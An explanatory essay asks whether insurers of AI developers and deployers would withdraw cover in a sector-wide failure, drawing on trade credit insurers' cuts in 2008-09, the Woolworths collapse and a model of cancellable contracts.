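# Would AI liability insurance survive a sector-wide failure? The precedent of trade credit insurance after 2008

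## How insurance works, and what changes when losses share a cause

Liability insurance pays the legal costs and damages that a company owes to others it has harmed. Companies that build advanced AI models (developers) and companies that use those models in their products or operations (deployers) both face such claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a few insurers selling cover written for AI while others add clauses that exclude it. A small, steady number of AI claims is ordinary business for an insurer. But a fault in one widely used model could expose thousands of insured companies to lawsuits at about the same time, and their cover might not still be there.

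Trade credit insurance pays a supplier when a business customer fails to pay for goods delivered on credit. In 2008 and 2009, when many customers looked likely to default together, insurers cut or cancelled cover across whole sectors. Whether AI liability insurers would do the same depends on contracts, information and governments, but the pressure to withdraw comes from fairly simple arithmetic.

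### Premiums, limits and capital

The buyer of an insurance policy pays a premium, usually every year, and in return the insurer agrees to cover a loss that may never happen. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. The deductible is the part of a loss that the buyer pays before the insurer pays anything, which gives the buyer a reason to be careful. Suppose a software company has a liability policy with a $10m limit and a $100,000 deductible. If a court orders it to pay a customer $3m, the company pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $2.9m. If the court orders $15m, the insurer pays only $10m. Many policies also have an aggregate limit, which NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, compiled by staff of the US insurance regulators' association, defines as a ceiling on total payments for one or more losses in a policy period. Several medium-sized claims can therefore use up the cover, just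 as one very large claim can.

Insurers can offer this by pooling risks. Nobody knows which policyholder will have a bad year, but the average loss across many policyholders is fairly predictable if their losses are largely unrelated. Leung and colleagues list independence of losses among their six conditions for a risk to be insurable.

An insurer can't predict its claims exactly, so it also holds capital, which is money beyond what it expects to pay out, for years when claims are high. European law requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with 99.5% confidence, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. Actuaries call the loss at that threshold the 1-in-200-year loss.

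Capital costs money even in years when the insurer doesn't use it, because the shareholders who provide it want a return. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits of a risk portfolio* (Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2013) describes the usual premium as the sum of the expected loss, expenses and a return on the capital that the policy ties up. The paper defines that capital as the bad-year loss minus the expected loss, and sets the return at 15% a year before tax.

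An insurer short of capital can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In excess-of-loss reinsurance, a common form, the insurer pays claims up to an agreed amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. The reinsurer also has to hold capital, and it depends on pooling just as the insurer does.

### Whose failure causes the loss

Trade credit insurance protects a supplier against its customers' failure to pay. Jones (2010), in *Trade Credit Insurance*, a primer for the World Bank, gives the example of a German toy manufacturer that buys a policy to cover its credit sales at home and abroad. If a customer goes bankrupt or does not pay within a set period, the insurer covers most of the unpaid invoice. Jones says this is normally no more than 85% to 90%, while *Trade Credit Insurance* by ICISA, the credit insurers' trade association, gives a range of 75% to 95%. For each customer, the insurer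 sets a buyer limit (more often called a "credit limit"), which is the most it will cover for sales to that customer. It then monitors the customer through sources such as financial statements, public records, visits, and information from the customer's other suppliers, according to *trade credit insurance*, a guide from the Association of British Insurers. If the customer weakens, the insurer can reduce or cancel the limit in the middle of the policy, but only for future deliveries. The insurance is cheap relative to the sales it covers. Jones reports that an estimated €5.3bn of premiums covered about €2.6tn of sales in 2008, or some 20 cents for every €100 sold.

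Liability insurance compensates outsiders, such as customers, business partners or members of the public, when the insured's own failure causes them a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google over false claims in an AI search feature, which had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. In such a dispute, a liability insurer would cover the technology company's legal fees and any damages, above the deductible and up to the limit. A liability insurer therefore has to assess the company it insures, whereas a credit insurer mostly assesses that company's customers.

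Years can pass between a harm, the lawsuit and the payment, and liability policies deal with the gap in two ways. An occurrence policy covers harm that occurs during the policy period, whenever the claim is made, while a claims-made policy covers claims first made during the policy period. If an AI design tool causes an injury in 2027 that leads to a lawsuit in 2030, the 2027 insurer pays under an occurrence policy, even if it stopped selling such cover in 2028. Under a claims-made policy, the 2030 insurer pays, if there is one. MyNewMarkets' *the difference between occurrence and claims made liability coverage forms* traces the claims-made form to slow-developing losses, where insurers could not tell which of their old policies, or how many, would apply.

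Claims-made policies usually also have a retroactive date and do not cover harm from before it. The NAIC glossary defines them more narrowly, requiring both the event and the claim to fall within the policy term, which in practice describes a policy whose retroactive date is its first day. If a company loses its insurer, an occurrence policy still covers harm that has already happened, but the end of a claims-made policy may leave the company without cover for harm that nobody has yet sued over. PropertyCasualty360's *claims made vs occurrence coverages* (2023) describes a free 60-day extension for reporting such claims after an insurer cancels or refuses to renew, with an option to buy a longer one. The free extension does not increase the policy's limit, so earlier claims may already have reduced the amount available.

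### Why more policies do not help

Variance is the standard measure of how far an outcome tends to stray from its expected value. Suppose an insurer has n similar policies, that the loss on each has variance s², and that any two losses have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The variance of the average loss per policy is then

s² [ (1 − r)/n + r ]

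The formula comes from adding up the terms in the variance of the total loss. There are n terms of size s², one for each policy, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair of policies. The variance of the average loss is this sum divided by n². As the insurer sells more policies, the contribution of the individual terms, s²/n, shrinks towards zero, while that of the pairs, rs²(n − 1)/n, approaches rs².

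If r is zero, only s²/n remains, and pooling works as well as it can. If r is 1, the variance is s² however many policies the insurer has. Even a small correlation limits how much pooling helps. With r at 0.05, the variance can never fall below s²/20, the same as for twenty unrelated policies. Going from a thousand policies to a million would then reduce the typical deviation of the average loss (the square root of the variance) by only about 1%, compared with 97% if there were no correlation.

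Busse and colleagues, two of whom worked for the reinsurer SCOR, show how a shared cause of loss affects prices. In their model, each policy is exposed to a loss six times, normally with a probability of one in six each time. In a crisis, which hits every policy at once, the probability rises to one in two. Without crises, the charge for capital falls from 3.000 per policy for an insurer with a single policy to 0.032 for an insurer with 10,000, against an expected loss of 10. With a 1% chance of a crisis, the expected loss rises only to 10.20, but the charge with 10,000 policies is 2.837, nearly ninety times as high. The effect is smaller in a second version of the model, which they consider more realistic. In that version, a crisis affects one exposure at a time instead of all six together, and the charge is 0.485, still about fifteen times the figure without crises.

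### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 liability policies, each with a $10m limit and a 1% chance per year of a full loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1% × $10m, or $100m a year.

If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year. More than nineteen claims will come in fewer than one year in 200, so the 1-in-200-year loss is roughly $190m. Now suppose instead that the only possible loss comes from a single event that has a 1% chance of happening each year and hits every policy. Each policyholder has the same risk as before, and the expected loss is still $100m a year. But the insurer now has no claims in 99 years out of 100, on average, and owes $10bn in the other. Because the event's yearly chance is greater than 1 in 200, the 1-in-200-year loss is the full $10bn.

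The table applies the pricing method of Busse and colleagues to both cases, leaving out expenses and any reinsurance.

| Illustrative figures | Independent losses | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100m | $100m |
| 1-in-200-year loss | about $190m | $10bn |
| Capital needed | about $90m | $9.9bn |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 15% | about $13.5m | about $1.5bn |
| Premium per policy | about $113,500 | about $1.6m |

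Insuring against a 1% risk costs about 1.1% of the limit when losses are independent and nearly 16% when they share a cause. At the higher price, a buyer would pay the full $10m limit in premiums in a little more than six years, so most would presumably choose to go uninsured. An insurer that overlooked the shared event and charged the lower price would hold $90m of capital against $10bn of claims.

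Real portfolios fall between these extremes, and the effect of any one policy depends on what else the insurer has on its books. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management*, a 2026 review of insurance for electricity systems, notes that portfolios with similar expected payouts can need very different amounts of capital when their losses are strongly correlated. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event produces claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues include a separate charge for it in the pricing formula they propose for AI policies, and they regard it as the most uncertain part of the price. Reinsurance spreads the cost more widely, but only if the event that hits one insurer does not also hit the others that the same reinsurer covers.

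The 1-in-200 test can also miss a rare shared event entirely. If the chance of the event falls from 1% to 0.4%, or one year in 250, the 1-in-200-year loss drops from $10bn to zero, because more than 199 years in 200 now pass without a claim. The event would still cost $10bn, but under this test alone the insurer would need no capital for it. Busse and colleagues find the same problem in their model, where a threshold test at 99% hardly reflects the crisis if there are 10,000 policies and the chance of a crisis is 0.1%. They prefer a measure that averages the losses beyond the threshold, which raises the capital charge almost ninefold in their model. In the example here, averaging over the worst 0.5% of years gives $8bn.

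### The argument from precedent

An insurer exposed to a shared cause can charge for the capital, sell less cover, exclude the cause, or keep a way out for when trouble approaches. Credit insurers had a way out and used it. The argument from precedent is that AI liability insurers would do likewise, and that developers and deployers would find themselves without cover in the middle of a sector-wide failure. It rests on five premises:

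1. Credit insurers withdrew cover in 2008 and 2009 because their losses were correlated and their contracts let them withdraw.
2. AI losses would also be correlated, for instance because many insured companies rely on the same few models.
3. AI liability insurers would also be able to withdraw.
4. They would learn of AI failures soon enough to withdraw before most of the losses fell on them.
5. Nobody else, whether another insurer, the industry itself or the state, would replace the cover.

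## What trade credit insurers did in 2008 and 2009

When trade credit insurers reduced their exposure in 2008, they mostly left policies in force and cut the limits on cover for individual buyers. A supplier could keep paying for a valid policy that did not cover sales to its largest customer.

### How an insurer cuts a buyer limit

The European Systemic Risk Board's *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022) describes the usual contract. One policy covers all of a supplier's sales to other businesses for a year, at a fixed price. Some contracts let the insurer stop covering new deliveries to a customer immediately, while others give the supplier a grace period during which new deliveries are still covered.

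Suppose a supplier delivers £100,000 of goods to a shop on the first of every month, the shop pays after 90 days, and the policy covers 90% of an unpaid invoice. On 15 September the insurer cancels the limit with immediate effect. The shop owes £300,000 for July, August and September, and those three invoices stay covered. The supplier keeps delivering, and the shop goes bankrupt on 15 November. By then it has paid for July and August but owes for September, October and November. The insurer pays £90,000 for September and nothing for the later months, so the supplier loses £210,000, compared with £30,000 if the limit had not been cancelled. If the shop had survived two more weeks and paid for September, the insurer would have owed nothing.

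One supplier told James Ball, writing for the trade magazine *The Grocer* in late 2009, that insurers had cut or withdrawn cover on almost all its customers. It kept supplying the largest ones without insurance because it had known them for years, but it demanded cash on delivery from the others or refused their orders. Many banks had begun to make small companies' overdrafts conditional on insurance for every invoice, so a supplier that lost its cover could lose its overdraft as well. *Growth insured* (Ji, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also finds, from companies' balance sheets, that insured invoices are easier to borrow against.

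The customer may never have known the insurance existed, but once it is gone, the customer may have to pay for stock weeks before selling any of it.

### Few sellers and low prices

Three insurers dominated this market. Euler Hermes (now Allianz Trade), Atradius and Coface took 27%, 19% and 15% of premiums worldwide in 2020, and a 2022 ESRB note says they had led the European market for some 20 years. New insurers need expensive computer systems and a large private store of data on who pays late, which keeps most of them out. Amlin, one of the smaller British sellers, left the business in November 2008 with 4% of the UK market, according to Insurance Times. A supplier that lost its cover therefore had few other insurers to try.

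Competition among the existing sellers had nonetheless pushed prices down. Stuart Lawson, who ran the credit insurance arm of the broker Aon, told the magazine of the UK treasurers' association ACT in June 2009 that premium rates had typically fallen by 35% to 40% over the previous five years, while insured exposures had grown by about 45%. He thought many leading insurers had been chasing revenue. In 2007, according to the Association of British Insurers, insurers collected £334m for covering £282bn of British companies' sales, or about 12 pence per £100. Claims that year, before the crisis had properly begun, came to £257m, or about 77% of premiums, and insurers had to pay their own costs out of the rest.

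### Claims and cuts

UK claims rose by 40% to £360m in 2008, and the number of claims in the last quarter, 8,366, was 51% higher than a year earlier. Claims also rose worldwide. *Loss Shocks in Export Credit Insurance Markets* (Van der Veer, 2019) reports a claims ratio (claims divided by premium income) of 85% in 2008, against an average of 43% in the five years before the crisis. The ratio stayed at around 84% in 2009, according to ICISA's *Increased Demand for Trade Credit Insurance, Challenges Ahead* (2010). Euler Hermes lost €68m in the final quarter of 2008 but made €83.6m over the year, about 80% less than in 2007, according to Insurance Times' *Collapse of Woolworths is contributing factor*. These results were bad but far from ruinous, and the insurers would say they avoided ruin by cutting limits.

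British retail, construction and property suffered most. Insurers withdrew cover from suppliers to the electrical retailers DSG and Kesa in late 2008 and lowered limits even on large food companies such as Premier Foods and Bakkavör. In February 2009, after world demand for steel fell, Euler Hermes reduced cover for suppliers to Corus, the first big UK industrial company affected.

No real-time figures on private export cover were public, as van der Veer notes, so outsiders could not follow the cuts sector by sector. Surveys give some idea of their reach. In one by the CBI, the employers' organisation, 72% of manufacturers said cover had become harder to get. Research by the British Retail Consortium, the shops' trade body, found that the loss of credit insurance had disrupted supply chains at half of large companies and a third of smaller ones. Four in five retailers said the loss of cover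 had affected at least a tenth of their suppliers.

The insurers had to make decisions about many buyers at once, with poor information. They had traditionally taken an absence of bad news about a company as a good sign, and they could no longer learn much about its cash from accounts filed months earlier. Susan Ross, also of Aon, told ACT that when insurers became worried about a sector or a country, they could not review every buyer in it, which led to "a lot of machine-driven decisions". Some of the companies that lost cover may therefore have been financially sound.

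McCain, the frozen chip maker, lost cover for a different reason. It refused to give Euler Hermes its monthly management accounts, so Euler Hermes stopped insuring McCain's suppliers. McCain told Ball that the withdrawal had done no harm because its suppliers had known the company for a long time.

Duncan Swift of the accountants Grant Thornton thought most of the cutting was over by April 2009. A year later the Berne Union, the international association of private and public export credit insurers, saw capacity returning and claims levelling off (Insurance Journal, 2010). Its members' short-term limits, for sales on credit of up to a year, fell from about $1tn in 2008 to about $700bn in 2009 and had recovered only to about $900bn by 2011. Their short-term claims fell from $2.4bn in 2009 to $1.3bn in 2011, then rose to $2.1bn in 2012 with the eurozone crisis, according to GTR's *Short-term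 insurance claims rise*.

### Woolworths

Woolworths, a British chain of about 800 general stores, is the best-known company to fail after losing cover. In early September 2008 *The Independent on Sunday* reported that credit insurers had withdrawn cover from the chain's suppliers. The company's advisers dismissed the story. Evans (2008) recalled in *Survival* that Woolworths confirmed the withdrawal days later, when it announced a half-year loss of about £100m.

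Coface, the last of the three big insurers to withdraw from Woolworths, decided to do so at the end of September, according to Retail Week. At about that time Atradius also withdrew from Entertainment UK, the group's wholesaler of music, games and films, which left only Euler Hermes covering the wholesaler's suppliers. DIY Week's *Last credit insurer pulls out of Woolworths* (2008) reported Coface's withdrawal on 9 October. Woolworths replied that many of its suppliers had never used credit insurance and that it was confident of a successful Christmas.

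Woolworths' sales then collapsed around the end of October 2008, according to *Weep for Woolies*, a BBC blog post from 27 November (Peston, 2008). The company was by then paying cash for its Christmas stock, and its debt reached its lenders' £385m limit. The lenders withdrew their support on 26 November, and Woolworths entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. On 22 December it announced that all 807 remaining stores would close by 5 January, with the loss of 27,000 jobs (Eurofound, 2008).

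Peston puts the loss of insurance at around the same time as the fall in sales. Trade press reports show that all three insurers had withdrawn cover from the stores' suppliers by early October, some weeks before the fall Peston describes, so they were not reacting to it. However, like-for-like sales had already dropped 3.2% in the half-year, and the Birmingham Post described customers drifting away to supermarkets and the internet. Brian Roberts, a retail analyst whom Evans quotes, thought the company's way of trading had been broken for a long time.

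Even so, the withdrawal took a lot of money out of the business. The stores bought more than £1.5bn of goods a year. If the suppliers of half those goods had been giving 90 days' credit and then asked for cash, Woolworths would have needed about £185m of extra funding, nearly half of its borrowing limit, just before the season when it spent most on stock. That would be enough to bring a collapse forward by months. But a company losing £100m in half a year, with sales about to fall by a tenth or more, would probably not have survived 2009 even with its cover intact. In Insurance Times' *Can pulled trade credit insurance bring down businesses?*, Peel Hunt's retail analyst John Stevenson blamed credit insurance for bringing down the furniture sellers Land of Leather and ScS, but thought it only hastened the collapse of other firms.

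The timing was good for the insurers. An insurer that stopped covering new sales in early September did so about twelve weeks before the collapse. Retailers like Woolworths commonly took up to 90 days to pay, according to DIY Week, so nearly all the invoices the insurer still covered would have fallen due before the collapse. Euler Hermes nevertheless paid claims to Woolworths suppliers, perhaps because it had continued to cover sales to the wholesaler for longer.

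Other companies took losses that the insurers had avoided. Zetar, a confectionery maker, had delivered its entire Christmas order without cover and faced a £1m loss. It also had to find another buyer for tens of thousands of Woolworths Easter eggs. The collapse also helped bring down Zavvi, a music and games retailer that ACT describes as a much more viable business.

### Cover withdrawn, and cover that fell with trade

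World trade fell steeply in the same months, so some cover would have disappeared even if no insurer had cut a limit. The best figures come from the Berne Union. *Export credit agencies to the rescue of trade finance* (Chauffour and Saborowski, 2010), by two economists working with the World Bank, compares the commitments of Berne Union members with world merchandise trade. *Testing the Trade Credit and Trade Link* (Auboin and Engemann, 2012), a World Trade Organization working paper, follows the members' short-term limits over a longer period. For Britain, Nick Starling gave totals on behalf of the Association of British Insurers in *Trade credit insurers*.

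| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK sales under cover | 2007 to 2008 | up 7%, from £282bn to £302.5bn | Starling |
| Private insurers' exposure, worldwide | 2009 | down about 10%, to €1.8tn | ICISA |
| All Berne Union cover | Q2 2008 to Q1 2009 | down 15% | Chauffour and Saborowski |
| Short-term Berne Union cover | Q2 2008 to Q1 2009 | down 22% | Chauffour and Saborowski |
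| Short-term Berne Union limits | Q2 2008 to Q1 2010 | down 28% | Auboin and Engemann |
| World merchandise trade | Q2 2008 to Q1 2009 | down 36% | Chauffour and Saborowski |

Starling offered the British increase as evidence that insurers had stood by their 14,086 policyholders. This evidence is weak because the British figure is a total for the whole of 2008, and the heaviest cuts came in the autumn and the following winter.

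ICISA's president, Clemens von Weichs, who also chaired Euler Hermes, described the 10% fall in exposure as "in line with lower trade volumes". But exposure here means the sum of buyer limits, and these ceilings do not move automatically with sales. If a customer's unpaid balance drops from £400,000 to £250,000, a £1m limit stays at £1m until the supplier or the insurer changes it. However, the ESRB estimates that suppliers in EU countries were using only about 40% of their limits at the end of 2019. If use was similarly low in 2008, insurers could have removed a lot of cover that no supplier was relying on.

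Trade fell by more than twice as much as total Berne Union cover, but that total probably understates how much private insurers withdrew because, as van der Veer points out, it combines private and public cover. Chauffour and Saborowski suggest that exporters wanted more insurance as their customers became riskier, and that state-backed agencies supplied some of it.

Premiums and enquiries are better evidence that insurers were supplying less cover while more companies wanted it. Premiums rose by about 25% on average, and by 30% to 40% in a number of sectors. They should have come under downward pressure if cover had shrunk only because companies were trading less. Over the same period, Aon's new enquiries grew by 30% and Coface's applications from US companies by 60%. The timing also fits a cut in supply, since short-term limits kept falling until early 2010, although imports had begun to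 recover in the second half of 2009.

Van der Veer comes closest to measuring the withdrawal itself. He studied the share of exports between pairs of countries that one of the big three insurers covered from 1992 to 2006. Because the measure is a share, a fall in trade alone doesn't reduce it. When the claims ratio on a pair of countries doubled, the insured share fell by about 11% on average and premiums rose by about 4%. The effect was stronger when the insurer was making a loss, and an extreme loss in one market made it quicker to cut cover in others, which suggests that it was running short of capital. The industry's claims ratio roughly doubled in 2008, so if the earlier pattern held, private insurers would themselves have cut the insured share of trade by about a tenth, and probably by more where they were losing money.

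### The effect on trade

The cuts may have reduced trade, but this is difficult to establish because companies also buy less insurance when they expect fewer sales. Short-term insured credit began to fall about one quarter before imports did, a pattern that either explanation would produce.

In *The Private Export Credit Insurance Effect on Trade*, van der Veer (2015) used data from one leading private insurer for 1992 to 2006 and found that insured exports raised total exports by more than their own value. The ESRB gives his estimate as about €1.3 of exports for every euro insured. Because exports can also raise demand for insurance, an earlier version of the study used the insurer's claims ratio as an instrument, a variable that shifts the supply of insurance but should not affect exports in any other way. The study gives good reason to think that private cover supports trade in ordinary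 times, but its data come from a single company and stop before the crisis.

Auboin and Engemann study the crisis using quarterly figures for 91 importing countries from 2005 to 2011. They first predict each country's insured credit from past claims, the money supply, national income and the exchange rate. They then test whether the predicted amount, which should be unaffected by imports, explains the country's imports. A 1% fall in insured credit goes with a 0.3% to 0.4% fall in imports, depending on the version of the model, and the effect is no stronger during the crisis than outside it. Using the upper figure, they attribute an 11% reduction in real imports to the 28% drop in insured credit.

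That number probably overstates the insurers' effect. When a country's importers are in financial trouble, claims rise, and those importers buy less whether or not anyone insures the sale. The model controls for national income and the crisis, which reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it. In the version that allows for lasting differences between countries, the instruments are also weak by the usual statistical test.

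The estimated effect also looks suspiciously large. Berne Union members covered a little over a tenth of world trade, so a 28% cut would have removed insurance from about 3% of it. An 11% fall in imports is almost four times that. As a rough comparison, applying Van der Veer's multiplier of 1.3 to the same cut gives a fall of a little under 4%. Auboin and Engemann use insured credit as a proxy for all trade credit, so their estimate may reflect the general credit shortage more than insurers' decisions.

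Most economists who looked at trade finance as a whole thought it played a minor part in the collapse in trade. *Trade and Trade Finance in the 2008-09 Financial Crisis*, an IMF paper (Dorsey, Saito and colleagues, 2011), concluded that it was not the major factor, partly because bank finance for trade fell by less than trade did. Hallaert, in a sceptical chapter of the World Bank's *Trade Finance during the Great Trade Collapse* (2011), points out that the estimated shortfall was 0.25% of trade finance and less than 0.2% of world trade when governments began to act in late 2008. Auboin and Engemann cite work that attributes about 80% of the fall in trade to demand.

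All of this research concerns trade between countries. The loudest complaints in Britain came from shops and their suppliers, many of them trading within the country, and none of these studies measures what happened to them.

### The charge against the insurers, and their reply

Bill Grimsey, who ran the DIY chain Focus, called credit insurers "fair-weather friends" and wanted the state to take over their business. Small firms' associations accused them of courting customers in good years and leaving as soon as conditions worsened. Critics feared that withdrawing cover would lead to further withdrawals, because suppliers would demand cash, their customers would run short of money and some would fail, and insurers would then see the sector as even riskier.

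The insurers replied that they had paid what they owed, kept most cover in place and given their customers early warning. The evidence supports what they said about payment, since claims exceeded 80% of premiums in both years.

The second reply is accurate for total cover but misleading for particular sectors. ICISA's members still had about 20 million limits in force in 2010, and they reported that 80% to 90% of policies were being renewed. Auboin and Engemann also find that higher claims reduced insured credit only slightly, which they attribute to insurers supporting existing customers. But insurers concentrated the 10% fall in exposure on weak companies and unpopular sectors, where some suppliers lost all their cover. The same fall would have troubled few suppliers if it had been spread evenly. ICISA's statement that the crisis had not affected capacity is also hard to reconcile with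 what Shaun Purrington, a regional director at Atradius, told ACT in 2009. He said that a company wanting cover on customers in very difficult sectors would find it "nearly impossible" to get.

Starling described a withdrawal of cover as an early warning, a form of risk advice to the supplier, and as "a symptom, not a cause" of a business in trouble. Zetar would have saved £1m if it had taken that advice about Woolworths. When an insurer cut cover for a whole sector without looking at each company, suppliers learned much less about their customers. Even accurate advice can do damage when every supplier receives it in the same month, because a customer that could have repaid them one at a time may be unable to pay them all in cash.

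Insurers' low premiums had made the cutback in cover sharper. At 12 pence per £100 of sales, a small rise in defaults was enough to wipe out their margin. Higher premiums in 2006 might have allowed them to maintain more cover in 2009.

By May 2009 the argument had cooled. Insurance Post's *Trade credit insurers calm the political waters* reports that retailers, brokers and insurers agreed on most things when they met members of parliament that month, including that the government's new top-up scheme had come too late to make much difference. Jane Milne of the British Retail Consortium, whose members had lost more than most, said they were not asking for a scheme that "second guesses the market".

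## Why credit insurers keep the right to cancel

Insurers already sold non-cancellable credit cover before 2008, but most suppliers instead bought policies that let the insurer cut a buyer limit at almost any time. The insurer's right to cancel therefore presumably benefited suppliers too. Yang, Bakshi and Chen (2021), in *Trade Credit Insurance: Operational Value and Contract Choice*, use a model of a single insured sale to work out how.

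### One insured sale

The model has two decision-makers, a supplier and an insurer. A buyer has ordered goods at a price r and will pay after delivery. If the supplier decides not to ship, it can sell the goods elsewhere for a lower but certain amount, r₀. The order of moves is as follows:

1. The supplier and the insurer agree on a premium and a deductible. In a cancellable contract they also agree on a refund.
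2. The insurer decides whether to spend money on monitoring the buyer. The supplier cannot verify whether it has.
3. An insurer that monitors may learn that the buyer's default risk is low, medium or high, and it shares the news.
4. Under a cancellable contract, the insurer may now cancel and pay the refund.
5. The supplier ships the goods or sells them elsewhere.
6. The buyer pays or defaults, and the insurer pays any claim still under cover.

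Cover smooths the supplier's cash flow, because a supplier that runs short after a default has to borrow expensively or sell assets in a hurry. The insurer also monitors the buyer's creditworthiness, and can usually find out more than the supplier can. If β is the buyer's updated chance of default, shipping is worthwhile only when (1 − β)r is at least r₀. A supplier that learns β has risen past that point can save money by not shipping.

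Full, guaranteed cover protects a supplier against losses but can undermine the monitoring that helps prevent them. The supplier has no reason to hold back a risky delivery, even if the insurer warns against it. If its warnings change nothing, the insurer has no reason to pay for monitoring.

Yang and colleagues assume that competition makes insurers sell at cost, and that the insurer cares only about its average result and never runs short of money. They also assume that losing cover does not make the buyer more likely to default. So the model can explain why an insurer would cancel cover even if it had unlimited capital and no fear of a general crisis.

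### Efficient and excessive cancellation

Suppose goods cost a supplier 80 and sell for 100 on credit. The supplier recovers its 80 if it does not ship, a defaulting buyer pays nothing, and the policy covers the whole price. The supplier and the insurer both learn of any news about the buyer before delivery. The figures here and below are illustrative.

If the buyer turns out to have a 40% chance of defaulting, shipping brings in 60 on average, a loss of 20. A supplier with cover that the insurer could not cancel would ship anyway, because it would receive 100 whether or not the buyer defaulted. The supplier would gain 20 and the insurer would expect to pay 40, a combined loss of 20 that cancelling the cover prevents.

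If the chance of default is 15%, shipping brings in 85 on average, and the supplier gains 5. But the insurer expects to pay 15 and gets no share of the supplier's profit, so it compares the 15 only with the refund. In general, it cancels when β(r − δ) is greater than f, where δ is the deductible and f is the refund. In the model, the refund cannot exceed the premium. If most buyers have a 1% chance of defaulting, the premium is little more than 1, so the refund is well below 15 and the insurer cancels.

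The supplier could still ship without insurance, but it would have a 15% chance of losing the goods and might then also have to borrow at a very high rate. If a default would cost it more than about 33 on top of the lost goods, the expected extra cost exceeds the average gain of 5 and it does not ship. Total Security Systems, a small supplier to British security companies, faced this choice in 2009 over a £100,000 order. It thought the buyer was unlikely to default, but it had lost its cover and turned the order down.

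Whether the right to cancel is worth having depends on which kind of news is more common. The table compares a cancellable policy with full cover that the insurer cannot cancel, for a supplier that will not ship without insurance. It leaves out monitoring costs.

| Illustrative figures, per order of 100 | Ordinary year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of news that default risk is 15% | 2% | 36% |
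| Chance of news that default risk is 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Average waste prevented by cancelling | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average gain from trade lost by cancelling | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Net value of the right to cancel | +0.30 | −1.00 |

A recession that mostly produced hopeless buyers would reverse the result. But recessions also lower the price suppliers can get for goods elsewhere, especially goods made for one customer, like Zetar's Woolworths Easter eggs. If the supplier could get only 50 for its goods elsewhere, shipping to the 40% buyer would gain 10 on average, so cancelling would be wasteful there too.

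A deductible can also discourage some risky sales, without any right to cancel. In the example, a deductible above 50 makes the supplier refuse the buyer with a 40% chance of default and still accept the one with a 15% chance. The usual uninsured share of about 10% is far too small to do this, because it costs the supplier only 4 on average against a margin of 20. But a supplier that buys insurance because it cannot absorb a loss gets little from a policy that leaves it to bear half the loss. A large deductible also leaves the insurer with less to lose, and so with less reason to monitor.

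Cancellable contracts therefore do better when the supplier has a good alternative use for the goods. If selling elsewhere beats shipping even to the medium-risk buyer, the insurer is right to be cautious, and Yang and colleagues show that a cancellable contract with no deductible then captures the full value of the insurance. Non-cancellable contracts tend to do better when the alternative is poor and, surprisingly, monitoring is cheap. Cheap monitoring lowers the premium and therefore the maximum refund, so the insurer gives up less by cancelling.

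The case for cancellable contracts strengthens again if the supplier cannot check the insurer's news. An insurer always gains by exaggerating the danger, so the supplier has no reason to believe a warning alone. A cancellation is more believable because the insurer must pay the refund. This supports the industry's description of withdrawal as advice. However, if the insurer cancels cover for both the 15% and the 40% buyer, the supplier cannot tell which of them is worth supplying without it.

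Taken literally, the model predicts far more cancelling than happens. Jones reports a 2008 premium of 20 cents per €100 of sales. At that price, even a full refund would be less than the expected claim on any buyer with more than a 0.2% chance of defaulting on the invoice, so the model predicts that the insurer would cancel. Insurers keep many such limits open because, as the ESRB says, they need long-term relationships with policyholders, and the model leaves out renewals because it covers only a single sale. Insurers are presumably more willing to cancel when the claims they can avoid this year are larger than the profits they hope to make from the same customers later.

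### When many buyers weaken together

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 of these orders, each from a different buyer, and a recession raises every buyer's default risk to 15%. Expected claims are 15,000. If the 15% rate is certain and the buyers default independently, actual claims will usually fall within about 2,300 of that total. Shipping all the goods would still produce an average gain of 5,000. A supplier would pay up to 20 per order for cover, so, ignoring the insurer's other costs, both sides would want to continue at any price between 15 and 20.

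But the policy fixed the price for the whole year, at a time when expected claims were about 1 per order. The insurer can cut 1,000 limits by changing a setting, which is easier than trying to renegotiate 1,000 prices.

Suppose also that nobody knows how bad the recession is, and that default risk is equally likely to be 5% for every buyer or 25% for every buyer. The expected claim is still 15 per order, but total claims will now be about 5,000 or about 25,000, so the insurer needs 10,000 of capital beyond expected claims. At the 15% return on capital that Busse and colleagues use, the price rises to 16.50, and suppliers would still buy. If investors demanded a 50% return during a crisis, the price would reach 20 and the supplier would gain nothing from trading.

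One insurer's cancellation can also lead others to cancel, as critics feared in 2009. If the first cancellation raises a buyer's default risk from 15% to 25%, shipping to that buyer loses 5 on average, and the next insurer has a good reason to cancel. Yang and colleagues leave this effect for later research.

### What moved insurers in 2008

An insurer may cancel cover because it has learned something about one buyer, because it wants to protect its own capital, or because it fears that a common cause will make many buyers default and cannot judge how many. The supplier may receive the same letter in all three cases, but each reason leaves different evidence in the record.

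If insurers cancel cover because of news about a buyer, the cancellations should be selective and come before the buyer fails. Woolworths fits this pattern, because insurers withdrew weeks before its sales collapsed. *Understanding Cancelable vs. Non-Cancelable Limits under Trade Credit Insurance Policies* (Aitken, 2013) lists breached loan conditions and serious cash shortfalls as typical triggers. According to a study cited by Yang and colleagues, insurers cancelled about €75bn of limits in the first few months of 2009. That was only about 4% of worldwide exposure, so insurers were still choosing where to cut.

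When insurers cut cover for a whole sector, they are acting on what its companies have in common, not on news about individual buyers. Aitken, an executive at Atradius, also lists industry-wide and country-wide problems as grounds for withdrawal. The Global Treasurer's *What Did We Learn About Trade Finance From the Financial Crisis?* (2011) describes insurers stopping limits for all customers in a sector, region or country.

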